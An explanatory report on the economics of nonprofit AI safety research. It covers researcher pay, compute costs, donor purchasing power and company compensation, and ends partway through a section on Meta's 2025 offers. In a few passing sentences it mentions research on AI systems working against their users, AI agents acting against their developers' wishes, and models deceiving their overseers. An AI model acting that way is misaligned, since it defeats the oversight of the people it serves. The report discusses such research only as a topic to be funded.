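# The rising cost of researchers and compute for nonprofit AI safety work

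## What nonprofit AI safety research spends money on

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and governance research, which deals with the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. Many of the people who do this work are employees of the companies that build AI. The rest work at nonprofits, universities and think tanks, largely on donated money, and these organizations hire from the same labor market and rent the same chips as the companies. Private spending on AI has grown very fast since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which has raised both the pay of AI researchers and the amount of computing that frontier research uses. Donors therefore have reason to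 ask how much research a dollar now buys and whether a lack of money is still what limits the field.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced the costs of both researchers and compute years before the boom. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it as a nonprofit research lab in December 2015 and announced $1 billion in funding commitments, but it received far less. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

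Pay was OpenAI's largest expense in 2016. American charities report their spending and the pay of their best-paid staff on a yearly tax return, Form 990. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the lab's returns, puts its spending that year at $11.2 million. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reports that over $7 million of that went to salaries and benefits. Sutskever, the research director, received $1.9 million. Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist, received about $808,000 although he joined only in March. The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* notes that OpenAI had recruited both men from Google, which helps explain their pay.

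By 2018, OpenAI was spending more on computing than on pay. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the 2018 return, lists $30.6 million for cloud computing and $15.4 million for pay and benefits, out of $51.5 million in total spending. The total had risen 80 percent in a year, while spending on staff had fallen slightly from $15.8 million.

In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that big clusters of chips matter less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released in December 2024 during its dispute with Musk, he argued that a lab can use computing either to run many experiments side by side or to run one large experiment quickly, and that 95 percent of progress came from running large experiments quickly. Until recently nobody had known how to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so Google's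 larger stock of chips had only let it run more experiments, and a university lab could keep up. He estimated that once engineers learned to combine the chips, the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

In July 2017 he asked for an increase from 600 chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for hardware and $5–6 million to run over the next year. That is more than the lab spent on everything in 2016. The same email includes a plan to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, because the lab was also short of "smart people trying out ideas".

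A nonprofit was badly placed to pay for this. Its rivals often belonged to companies with cloud businesses, and Fortune (2019) pointed out that they therefore did not have to pay market rates for server time. OpenAI did not always pay market rates either. In a second post of December 2024, OpenAI (2024) counted $137 million in cash donations over the nonprofit years, plus computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. These credits and discounts from possible competitors came to roughly three quarters of the cash, but the lab still concluded that donations could not cover what it wanted to do.

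In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that it expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people", and that it wanted to offer staff "startup-like equity", which a nonprofit cannot do because it has no shares. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The new arm raised over $100 million that year and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

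These explanations come from OpenAI itself, which wrote the 2024 versions while Musk was suing it over the change and chose which emails to publish. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the 2018 tax return predates the lawsuit and supports the part of the explanations about computing.

The episode applies only partly to safety research. OpenAI set out to build the most capable AI in the world, while a safety nonprofit mostly studies systems that somebody else has paid to train, so it can do useful work with a small fraction of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2018. It can't make the same saving on salaries, because it often wants to hire the same people as the companies.

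### Who does the work and who pays for it

A few kinds of organization do this work outside the AI companies. Research nonprofits run alignment projects with their own staff. Redwood Research in Berkeley, for example, studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to work against its users. Evaluators test what AI systems can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, do research and train doctoral students. Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain write for officials and legislators. Epoch AI, which collects data on computing, spending and model performance, is somewhere between an evaluator and a think tank.

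Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, while Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic research. Governments also contribute, including Britain's through its AI Security Institute. OpenAI's original nonprofit has begun to make grants from its stake in the company. It has been called the OpenAI Foundation since a reorganization that OpenAI's *Our structure* dates to October 2025.

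### What the money buys

Researchers' time is the first item on any of these budgets. The cost of a researcher-year includes salary, benefits, payroll taxes and a desk, and the outside market largely sets the salary. According to its 2024 tax return, in the copy on Siviq, Redwood set its pay by looking at what machine learning engineers earn in the San Francisco Bay Area, offer letters its own staff had received from other employers, and the salaries OpenAI had reported as a nonprofit.

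Management is easy to overlook because it is rarely listed as a separate expense. Somebody has to choose projects, notice when one is failing, and hire and supervise junior staff, and a good researcher may be bad at all of it. Redwood does list it separately, with $105,000 going to a contractor for "research management".

Researchers pay for computing by the GPU-hour or by the token. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. Researchers rent GPU-hours when they need to retrain a model or record its internal activity as it works. For that they use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word, and companies charge by the token for the use of models that they keep on their own machines. Researchers send text to these models and get text back through an interface called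 an API, and they pay with cash or with API credits, which are prepaid or donated use. The cost of such an experiment is the number of runs, times the tokens in each run, times the price of a token. If a team tests a model on 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the model reads and writes a million tokens per attempt, one result takes five billion tokens. The team will probably want to repeat the test when the next model comes out.

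Nonprofits can also use tokens for work they would once have had to hire somebody to do, which makes salary and computing budgets less distinct than they used to be. METR uses the free tokens it gets from AI companies for evaluations and, according to its website, for research and engineering.

### Access to frontier models

Some safety research needs access that a donor may not be able to buy at any price. A handful of companies own most frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. Anyone with a credit card can send text to a released model, but many safety questions require access to the model's internal activity, a version without its safeguards, an unreleased version, or records of how the company's own engineers use it. Companies don't sell this access as an ordinary product. They have reasons to withhold it, including trade secrets, security and the chance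 of an embarrassing result, and they can grant it to one research group and refuse another. Researchers can use an open-weight model instead only if it has the abilities or bad behavior they want to study.

Some safety research needs the cooperation of AI companies as well as money. METR's *Why donate?* describes one example, the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the leading companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Donations to METR could not have replaced their participation, because the study was about what went on inside the companies.

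METR takes no money from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so that nobody can accuse it of going easy on a sponsor. But it relies on those companies for access and for what it calls "significant free tokens". A donor could pay for the tokens, but METR would still depend on the companies for access.

### How the mix differs between organizations

A theory group is the simplest case. The Alignment Research Center, also in Berkeley, works largely with mathematics, on questions such as what it would take to explain a neural network's behavior rigorously. Such a group needs exceptional people with enough time, but it can spend little on computing and do much of its work without any company's permission.

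An experimental alignment group such as Redwood has a quite different budget. Its Form 990 for 2024 shows $2.9 million in spending, including a $680,000 transfer to another nonprofit, which leaves about $2.2 million for its own work. Redwood spent $842,000 on pay and benefits, $473,000 on computing from two cloud companies, and $150,000 on the use of OpenAI's models. That is about 74 cents on computing and tokens for every dollar spent on employees. The real ratio may be higher, because charities list only their largest contractors on Form 990 and include smaller bills under general headings. It may also be lower if research contractors are counted as staff. Either way, a grant that covered only salaries would have left these researchers with little computing or model access for experiments.

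An evaluator's accounts are a poor guide to the resources it needs. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, according to figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It uses many tokens because it has to run each new model through long tasks many times, but when a company supplies them free, the cost may not appear as cash spending. Anyone judging METR's needs from its tax return would underestimate both how much computing it uses and the effect of losing free access.

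A governance think tank also mainly needs people, but with different backgrounds, such as lawyers, economists, former officials and a few engineers who can explain the technology to the rest. It pays for travel and meetings but for very few GPU-hours. It needs access to legislators and to company staff who will talk. Epoch AI does more technical work than most think tanks, but computing still looks like a modest part of its spending. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists, among other grants, $600,000 for a computing budget in July 2026 and $22.7 million for general support in October, some of which may also go on chips.

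The boom therefore does not affect all nonprofits in the same way. When researchers' pay rises, nearly all of a theory group's budget is affected, while a fall in the price of computing saves it little. For Redwood in 2024, the two changes could have nearly canceled out.

### The marginal dollar

People who assess charities often start with the average value of a dollar, which is total output divided by total spending. A group that spends $2 million and completes ten good studies has spent an average of $200,000 on each. A donor deciding whether to give needs to know the marginal value, which is how much the next dollar would add to the work already under way, and this can differ greatly from the average. If Q(B) is the research an organization produces with budget B, the average value of a dollar is Q(B)/B and the marginal value is the slope of Q at the present budget.

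If researchers at the group with the ten studies spend their afternoons waiting for chips, $50,000 of GPU-hours might yield an eleventh study, because the group is already paying their salaries. If they have all the chips they can use and the group has failed for a year to find another researcher worth hiring, the same $50,000 might yield nothing. The average cost is $200,000 a study in both cases, but the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output, is different.

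The marginal value of money does not always fall as a budget grows. Sutskever's argument in 2017 implied that extra chips would do little to make a lab competitive until its cluster reached a certain size. Musk went further in December 2018, telling OpenAI that even several hundred million dollars would be too little and that it should raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Thresholds matter less in safety research, because a team can run an informative experiment on a model that someone else has trained, but an evaluator that can afford only half of a test may still have nothing to publish.

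Insiders name different constraints. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that fundraising limits the organization's recruiting "to some degree", especially given what AI companies now offer, so METR could hire more people if it could pay more. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety urges strong grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, but names staff time as the main limit on Coefficient's own impact. The same post warns that Coefficient will keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. If so, a smaller donor willing to review the rejected proposals may find uses for money that the largest funder has passed over.

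A donor also has to ask what would happen without the gift. If a large funder would fill any gap in a group's budget, a small donation to that group mostly saves the large funder money, and the donation's effect is whatever that funder does with the savings.

Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, or about $35 million a year, compared with the $2.2 million Redwood spent on its own work in 2024. Redwood's past research is a reason to think well of its judgment, but a donor cannot infer from it what the last of those $35 million will achieve each year. That depends on whether Redwood can find enough researchers, managers and access to models to use the money.

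## Economic theory of rising pay and a donor's purchasing power

### A price index for research

A price index measures how much less research a dollar buys when pay and chip prices rise. The simplest kind, a fixed-basket index, is the current cost of everything an organization bought in a starting year, divided by what it cost then. If s is the share of the starting budget spent on each input, and r is that input's current price divided by its starting price, the index is the sum of s × r over all inputs. A dollar now buys 1/index as much as it did in the starting year.

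The figures in the next two examples are invented. An experimental alignment lab spends 60 percent of its budget on pay, 30 percent on compute and 10 percent on everything else. Pay then rises 60 percent, the price of a GPU-hour rises 38 percent, and other prices stay the same. The index is 0.60 × 1.60 + 0.30 × 1.38 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 1.47, so a dollar buys 68 percent of what it did. A donor who gave the lab $1 million before would now have to give $1.47 million to fund the same work. Pay accounts for about three quarters of the increase. Even if compute became free, the index would be 1.06.

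A governance think tank spends 85 percent on pay, 5 percent on compute and 10 percent on everything else. Its pay rises by only 30 percent, because AI companies compete less for lawyers and economists than for engineers. Its index is 0.85 × 1.30 + 0.05 × 1.38 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 1.27, so a dollar given to it buys 78 percent of what it did before. The think tank loses less purchasing power than the lab, even though it spends a larger share of its money on people.

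A fixed basket can overstate the loss of purchasing power, because organizations buy more of whatever has become relatively cheaper. Suppose the lab's pay rises 60 percent while GPU prices halve. The fixed-basket index is 1.21, so a dollar buys 83 percent of what it did before. If the lab can replace enough staff time with computing to keep each input's share of spending constant, the right index is 1.60^0.6 × 0.50^0.3 = 1.08, and a dollar buys 93 percent. The correction is small when both prices rise together, as in the first example.

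The index can also understate the loss, because it holds the amount of computing fixed. If the lab needs three times as many GPU-hours to run an experiment that others still find informative, it needs 2.30 times its old budget to stay relevant, although the price index is still 1.47. The index also doesn't measure research output. If AI coding tools let the same staff and chips produce 50 percent more research, the lab would get about as much research per dollar as before (0.68 × 1.5 = 1.02), even though each dollar buys about a third less staff time and computing.

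The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, uses an actual index built in much the same way. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, compiles the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index from the prices of staff, supplies and equipment. According to NIH's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index* (2025), the yearly change in this index shows how much NIH's budget must change to keep its purchasing power. NIH's 2026 budget of $47.5 billion is 75 percent bigger than its 2003 budget, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) estimates that it buys 10.3 percent less after adjusting for this index.

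### When donors raise pay themselves

An index measures a rise in pay without explaining it. Donors may cause part of the rise, because when several funders increase their grants at once, their grantees compete for the same people.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, analyzes government research subsidies using the identity E = N × w, where E is spending on research, N is the number of scientists and engineers, and w is their average wage. If N cannot change, every extra dollar of spending goes into wages. A single firm that wins a grant can still hire more scientists, but only from other firms.

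In practice the number of researchers usually changes somewhat with pay. The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the number of available researchers rises when pay rises by one percent. If e is constant, the number of researchers is L = A × w^e, where w is pay and A is a constant that reflects how many people have the skills. Total spending on pay is w × L = A × w^(1+e), so pay is proportional to spending raised to the power 1/(1+e). Doubling spending therefore multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1+e)) and the number of researchers by 2^(e/(1+e)).

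| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay when spending doubles | Rise in number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% |

Hiring one more researcher adds more than one salary to the total wage bill, because attracting that person means raising the wage, and everyone already employed gets the raise. The full cost is w × (1 + 1/e), where w is the wage and e is the elasticity of labor supply. At an elasticity of 3, the cost is one and a third salaries. At 0.5, it is three salaries, two of which go to existing researchers.

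Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined whether government research funding raises the wages of American scientists and engineers. Most research spending is pay, and the supply of researchers responds little to wages, so he argued that much of any increase in funding should end up as higher salaries. He used wage data for 1968 to 1994 from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. Federal research money in those years went heavily to defense, so he could compare engineers in defense-related fields with others. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), pay rose with federal spending for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates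 of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

In an example Romer gives, federal research spending rose 11 percent as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984, which by Goolsbee's estimates raised the wages of physicists by 6.2 percent and of aeronautical engineers by 5 percent. Putting those numbers into the formula above gives elasticities of about 0.7 and 1.1. These figures are rough because the calculation ignores the research that companies paid for. Total spending may well have risen by less than 11 percent, in which case the true elasticities were lower.

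NIH's history suggests a more responsive supply. Congress doubled the agency's budget from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003. Inflation-adjusted figures from the Congressional Research Service imply that the prices NIH paid rose 18 percent over those five years and the quantity of research inputs it bought rose 68 percent, almost exactly what the formula gives at an elasticity of 3. This is not a clean measurement of the elasticity either. Some of the 18 percent was ordinary inflation, which would have happened without the extra money. On the other hand, doubling NIH's budget did not double the demand for biologists, because NIH also buys supplies and equipment and was not the only employer of biologists. Still, NIH got much more research than a fixed supply would have allowed.

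Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) also provide direct evidence against Goolsbee's conclusion that public money displaces private research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, they used changes in defense spending to isolate the effect of public funding across industries in many rich countries and firms in France. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research. In another version of the abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, they add that the increase reflected growth in research jobs, "not just higher labor costs".

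The two results may be compatible. Romer presents the wage effect as strongest in the short run, while Moretti and colleagues relate private research to government spending in earlier years, by which time firms have been able to recruit and people to train or move. A donor who doubles grants for AI safety within a year should expect an elasticity closer to Goolsbee's, while one who commits to the same increase over a decade can hope for a higher one.

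Romer considers a defense of research subsidies that applies well to AI, which is that money could still buy more equipment even if it bought no more scientists. He replies that a government that wants more equipment should subsidize it directly, since most of a general subsidy goes to pay. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending when he wrote. Computing takes a much larger share of an experimental alignment lab's budget, so paying for chips is a serious alternative for a donor who suspects that more salary money would only bid up pay. Romer himself preferred programs that increase the number of trained people. These programs raise A in the formula, which lowers the pay employers need to offer for a given number of researchers.

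### When nonprofits are too small to affect pay

The formula above assumes that the people doubling their spending are the only employers. This fits the market for AI engineers poorly, since most of them work for companies. In an alternative view, nonprofits are small employers that take the wage companies pay as given.

Suppose, with invented figures, that nonprofits account for $2 of every $100 that employers spend on AI researchers' pay, and that the elasticity is 0.5. If donors double the nonprofits' budgets, total spending rises by 2 percent and pay by 1.3 percent. The nonprofits can then employ 97 percent more people, almost all of whom would otherwise have worked at companies. On this view, donors don't need to worry about bidding up pay.

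They do need to worry about what the companies spend. If the companies double their spending in the same example and the nonprofits' budgets stay the same, pay rises by 58 percent and the nonprofits can afford 37 percent fewer researchers. Goolsbee described the same kind of harm to bystanders in the 1980s, when computer manufacturers that received no federal money had to pay their electrical engineers more because the government was paying for defense research. Safety nonprofits are now in those manufacturers' position, because AI companies' spending raises researchers' pay as the government's spending raised engineers' pay.

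Large companies may even gain from high wages. *Defensive Hiring*, an economics paper on American firms, argues that established companies recruit researchers partly to raise wage costs for potential competitors, and that this works best when the supply of researchers is inelastic. A safety nonprofit would face the same wages, even though it is not a competitor in that sense.

Which view is right depends on how narrowly one defines the market. Nonprofits are a tiny part of the market for people who can train neural networks, but they may be most of the market for people who have spent five years studying how models deceive their overseers, or for grantmakers who can judge such work. If three funders all try to hire experienced AI safety grantmakers in the same year, they will mostly be bidding against one another.

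The narrow markets are connected to the wide one, though. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) models the labor market for engineers and scientists as a set of connected markets, in which many engineers can do a physicist's or mathematician's work. Higher pay in one market draws people from the others. The supply of labor in a narrow specialty can therefore be inelastic this year but much more elastic once people from neighboring fields have had time to learn it.

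### The superstar effect

A single wage w is also a simplification. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the best-paid researchers at the leading companies may earn over a hundred times as much as the average AI postdoc. If they were also a hundred times better at research, every nonprofit would need researchers that hardly any could afford.

The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 how small differences in ability can produce large differences in income. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* summarizes his two-part explanation. First, a performer can serve a huge audience at once, as a singer does with a recording. Second, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, because several mediocre performances do not add up to one outstanding one. When both conditions hold, nearly everyone buys from the best, who earns far more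 than someone almost as good. Epoch AI's example is the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics, where Usain Bolt finished 0.12 seconds ahead of a runner whom few people remember. Truck drivers can't reach a large market this way, and Epoch finds that those at the 90th percentile earn only 1.4 times as much as the median driver, compared with a ratio of 4.2 for actors.

Epoch argues that AI researchers meet both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches all its users at once, so a slightly better researcher can be worth much more. As a hypothetical example, if a model earns a company $20 billion a year and hiring one researcher instead of the next-best candidate would raise that by 0.5%, the company could pay that researcher up to $100 million a year more without losing money.

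An AI company with a limited number of chips can't easily replace an outstanding researcher with several lesser ones. Epoch imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to get the same two insights and there are no spare chips for an eleventh experiment. The company will pay heavily for the third insight, so the pay gap mostly reflects how much that insight is worth to the company, and the gap in ability may be small.

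Other factors also widen the gap. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay almost anything for a slightly better chance of winning. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, and many manage teams. *Superstars & Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026) notes more generally that wages need not be proportional to skill when a worker's output can't be separated from their job or equipment. For example, a researcher with 50,000 chips will look more productive than the same person with 50. Some economists doubt that stars are better at all. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) holds that stars in the arts are often no more talented than many far less successful artists.

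Nobody has a good measure of research ability, as Epoch acknowledges, so the theory shows only that the gap could be small. If it is, a nonprofit that loses a candidate to a company for ten times the salary may be able to hire someone nearly as good for much less. But good judgment about which experiments to run may matter even more to nonprofits than to companies, because nonprofits have fewer chips. Every AI company can also use the safety methods that nonprofits publish, but nonprofits earn nothing from that use, so even very valuable work brings in no money to match a company's offer.

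### Accepting less pay for preferred work

Nonprofits can still hire below the company wage if researchers value the work. A researcher will take the nonprofit job when the pay gap is no larger than the amount they would give up to do that work instead of the company's. Economists call this gap a compensating differential.

The pay people give up for better working conditions is hard to measure, because the most able people tend to get jobs with both higher pay and better conditions. Suppose a strong biologist is offered $120,000 for a job that lets her publish her research and $140,000 for one that doesn't, while a weaker biologist's only offer is $90,000 for a job without publishing. The job with publishing pays more than the $115,000 average of the two without it, so freedom to publish seems to come with higher pay. But the strong biologist would give up $20,000 by taking the job that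 lets her publish.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received before choosing a job. Offers that gave more freedom to do science paid less, even among employers other than universities. The pattern disappeared when he compared offers across people without adjusting for ability, as one would expect if better scientists are offered both more money and more freedom.

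Researchers differ a great deal in how much pay they will give up for the freedom to publish. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists on how much extra pay they would want from a company that did not let them publish. Some wanted no extra pay. Those who cared most about publishing wanted the most, and those with greater ability and better training also wanted more. The last result is encouraging for a nonprofit, because it suggests freedom to publish can attract strong candidates in particular.

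The variation also makes growth more expensive. A small nonprofit can fill its posts with the people who care most about its mission and accept the largest pay cuts. As it grows, it has to recruit people who would accept only smaller cuts. If it pays everyone in similar posts the same, its average cost per researcher will rise even if company pay stays flat.

A boom in company pay makes this harder, and how much harder depends on whether people would give up a share of their salary or a fixed amount. Say a researcher would give up a third of any salary to work on safety at a nonprofit. If the company's offer doubles from $300,000 to $600,000, the nonprofit's must double too, from $200,000 to $400,000. If the researcher would give up a fixed $100,000 a year, the nonprofit's offer must rise from $200,000 to $500,000, two and a half times as much. Studies of biologists in ordinary job markets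 can't settle which is closer to the truth when company pay multiplies within a few years. A sense of mission doesn't always favor nonprofits either, since some people believe they can do more for safety inside an AI company.

### Binding constraints

Saying that a field is "short of talent" or "short of compute" implies that it would produce more research if it had more of that resource. An organization's research is limited by its budget and by constraints that spending can't remove this year, such as the number of suitable candidates, its managers' time or a company's willingness to grant access to a model. If Q is the most research the organization can produce within all these limits, economists define the shadow price of a limit b as λ = ∂Q/∂b, the extra research it could produce if that limit rose by one unit and the others stayed the same. λ is positive if the limit holds back research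 and zero if the organization already has as much of that resource as it can use.

Several limits can hold back research at once. The binding constraint is then the limit that would add the most research if raised by a given percentage, say 10 percent, which is the one with the largest λ × b. Using percentages makes dollars, researchers and GPU-hours comparable.

Suppose each study at a lab needs two researcher-years, 50,000 GPU-hours and a quarter of a manager's year. For the year, the lab has 12 researchers, 200,000 GPU-hours and two managers. That is enough researchers for six studies and enough managers for eight, but only enough computing for four. Hiring another researcher would not allow another study. Another 50,000 GPU-hours would allow a fifth study, and 50,000 more would allow a sixth. Beyond that, more computing would not help without more researchers. Real research is less rigid,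 because a researcher can often design an experiment that needs less computing, but one input commonly limits output in this way.

If the lab says it is short of compute, a donor should ask why it doesn't buy more. If it can rent a GPU-hour for $2 but has spent its budget, money is the binding constraint, and $100,000 will produce another study. If it has money in the bank but the cloud company has no chips to rent, compute is the constraint, and a donation will produce nothing until chips become available. Likewise, when a company refuses access to a model that a study needs, the shadow price of money for that study is zero, meaning that an extra dollar would not advance it.

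### Talent shortages and the market price

Economists often suspect that an employer who complains of a talent shortage is refusing to pay the market wage. Americans had this argument about engineers in the 1950s, and Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* whether there was a shortage and in what sense one could exist. In his own paper, Arrow defines a labor shortage as unfilled vacancies, meaning that firms want to hire more workers than they can find at the current wage. In the textbook account, employers then raise pay until the vacancies disappear, so a lasting shortage suggests that they are refusing to raise it enough.

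A nonprofit that reports a shortage of talent is sometimes short of money instead. If it advertises a job at $200,000 and finds nobody, then advertises it at $350,000 and gets three excellent applicants, the first salary was too low. Its reluctance to offer more may still have been sensible. Suppose it already employs ten people at $250,000 in similar jobs and has to pay a new hire $400,000. If it raises everyone to the same level, the new hire costs $1.9 million in the first year, because $1.5 million goes to existing staff. A donor who offers to cover only the new salary leaves that $1.5 million unfunded.

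The suspicion is wrong when too few people have the skill and it takes years to learn. Higher pay then moves experts from one employer to another. A single nonprofit can always fill its vacancy by paying more, but the field as a whole gains nothing if the new hire comes from another safety nonprofit. It does gain a researcher if the hire comes from a company team that was making models more powerful.

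Training responds slowly to pay, partly because universities have little incentive to adjust quickly. Romer estimated that students give up four to eight years of earnings to get a doctorate, and found that leading science departments gave applicants no information about their graduates' earnings. The number of American undergraduate degrees in computer science was about the same in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, although the personal computer and the internet arrived in between. Immigration responded faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year to U.S. citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. A nonprofit that can hire abroad or sponsor visas therefore has a more elastic supply of researchers than one that can't.

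A shortage can also last when employers are raising pay as they should. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) applies to engineers Arrow's model from the year before, in which pay rises in proportion to the number of vacancies while demand keeps growing. Suppose that demand for safety researchers grows by 100 jobs a year, that each $1,000 added to pay removes five vacancies, and that employers raise pay by $200 a year for every vacancy in the field. Pay ends up rising by $20,000 a year, just fast enough to keep the shortage from growing, and 100 vacancies remain open for as long as the growth continues. The wage that would fill them stays $20,000 above what employers offer, but only because it keeps rising with demand. If employers reacted twice as fast, there would be 50 vacancies, but pay would still rise by $20,000 a year.

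In other cases capable people exist and would accept the salary, but nobody has identified them. Autor distinguishes talent that is rare from talent that employers have failed to discover. Higher pay does little to help employers discover talent, because an employer that can't tell which applicants are good will just have more applicants to choose from. A donor who suspects that good candidates are being missed should fund trials, such as short paid research projects, and see how many participants are good enough to hire.

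## Pay records from companies, nonprofits and universities

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, which nonprofits don't have. A fair comparison therefore has to separate base salary from total compensation, which also includes bonuses and the value of the shares.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a postdoc earns about $50,000 a year, many researchers at the leading companies earn about $1 million, and a few stars earn over $30 million. The postdoc figure comes from National Science Foundation data. The figure for company researchers comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. The figure for stars comes from news stories, the weakest evidence of the three.

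### What AI companies pay

The best figures for a whole company come from Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the company spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026. According to TecStudio's *Documento da Anthropic revela gasto de US$ 107 mil por mês* (2026), $1.1 billion of that quarter's $1.7 billion was stock. At that rate, annual spending on each of the roughly 5,300 staff would average about $830,000 in stock and $450,000 in everything else, including salary, bonuses, health insurance and payroll taxes.

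These are averages for everyone at Anthropic, including salespeople and recruiters, and researchers probably get more. They also exclude shares promised to early employees that become theirs only when the share offering is completed. According to the filing, these shares will add billions of dollars in stock costs that day.

The filing is much less useful for measuring how fast pay has risen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that staff costs in the first half of 2026 were 486 percent higher than a year earlier. Stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million. Anthropic attributes both to hiring. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and added about 4,400 in the next 21 months. Its payroll would have multiplied even if the pay for each job had stayed the same.

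Anthropic can also afford to raise pay much further. According to TecStudio, staff costs took 15 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a 20 percent raise for everyone would have cost it 3 percent of revenue. At METR, where salaries were about half of spending in 2024, the same raise would have cost about 10 percent of the budget.

OpenAI's stock pay is higher still, averaging $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) takes this figure from the Wall Street Journal. The average is around six times what Google gave its staff before going public, after adjusting for inflation. Salaries are additional and start above $200,000 for many roles. Some researchers and engineers also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars in 2025, according to CTech.

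A typical employee may get much less than the $1.5 million average. For example, the average would be the same if 400 people received $10 million each and the other 3,600 received about $556,000 each. A nonprofit trying to hire one of the 3,600 would then face a much smaller pay gap than one based on the average, though still a large one.

Base salaries vary far less than stock. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta pays research engineers a base salary of up to $440,000 and that stock and bonuses can double or triple the total. Simplify's *What Is a Member of Technical Staff (MTS)?* gives a range of roughly $300,000 to $425,000 for base salaries at Anthropic. Simplify, a job site, is a weaker source than a securities filing, but its range fits the $450,000 a year that Anthropic spends per person on everything except stock.

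Safety staff at these companies get shares too. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. If that person received only the company's average amount of stock, the salary would be little more than a quarter of their total pay. Company adverts generally don't state the value of shares or bonuses. California has required most employers to include a pay range in their adverts since 2023, but the range only has to cover salary.

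### Meta's offers in 2025

The largest reported pay figures come from Meta's attempt to staff a new "superintelligence" laboratory in the summer of 2025, and they show how unreliable such figures can be. *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025), published on June 18, reported a podcast claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Nine days later, *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) cited a leaked Meta meeting and a researcher whom Meta had recruited. Both indicated that Meta was offering packages worth many millions but that nobody was getting a $100 million signing bonus.

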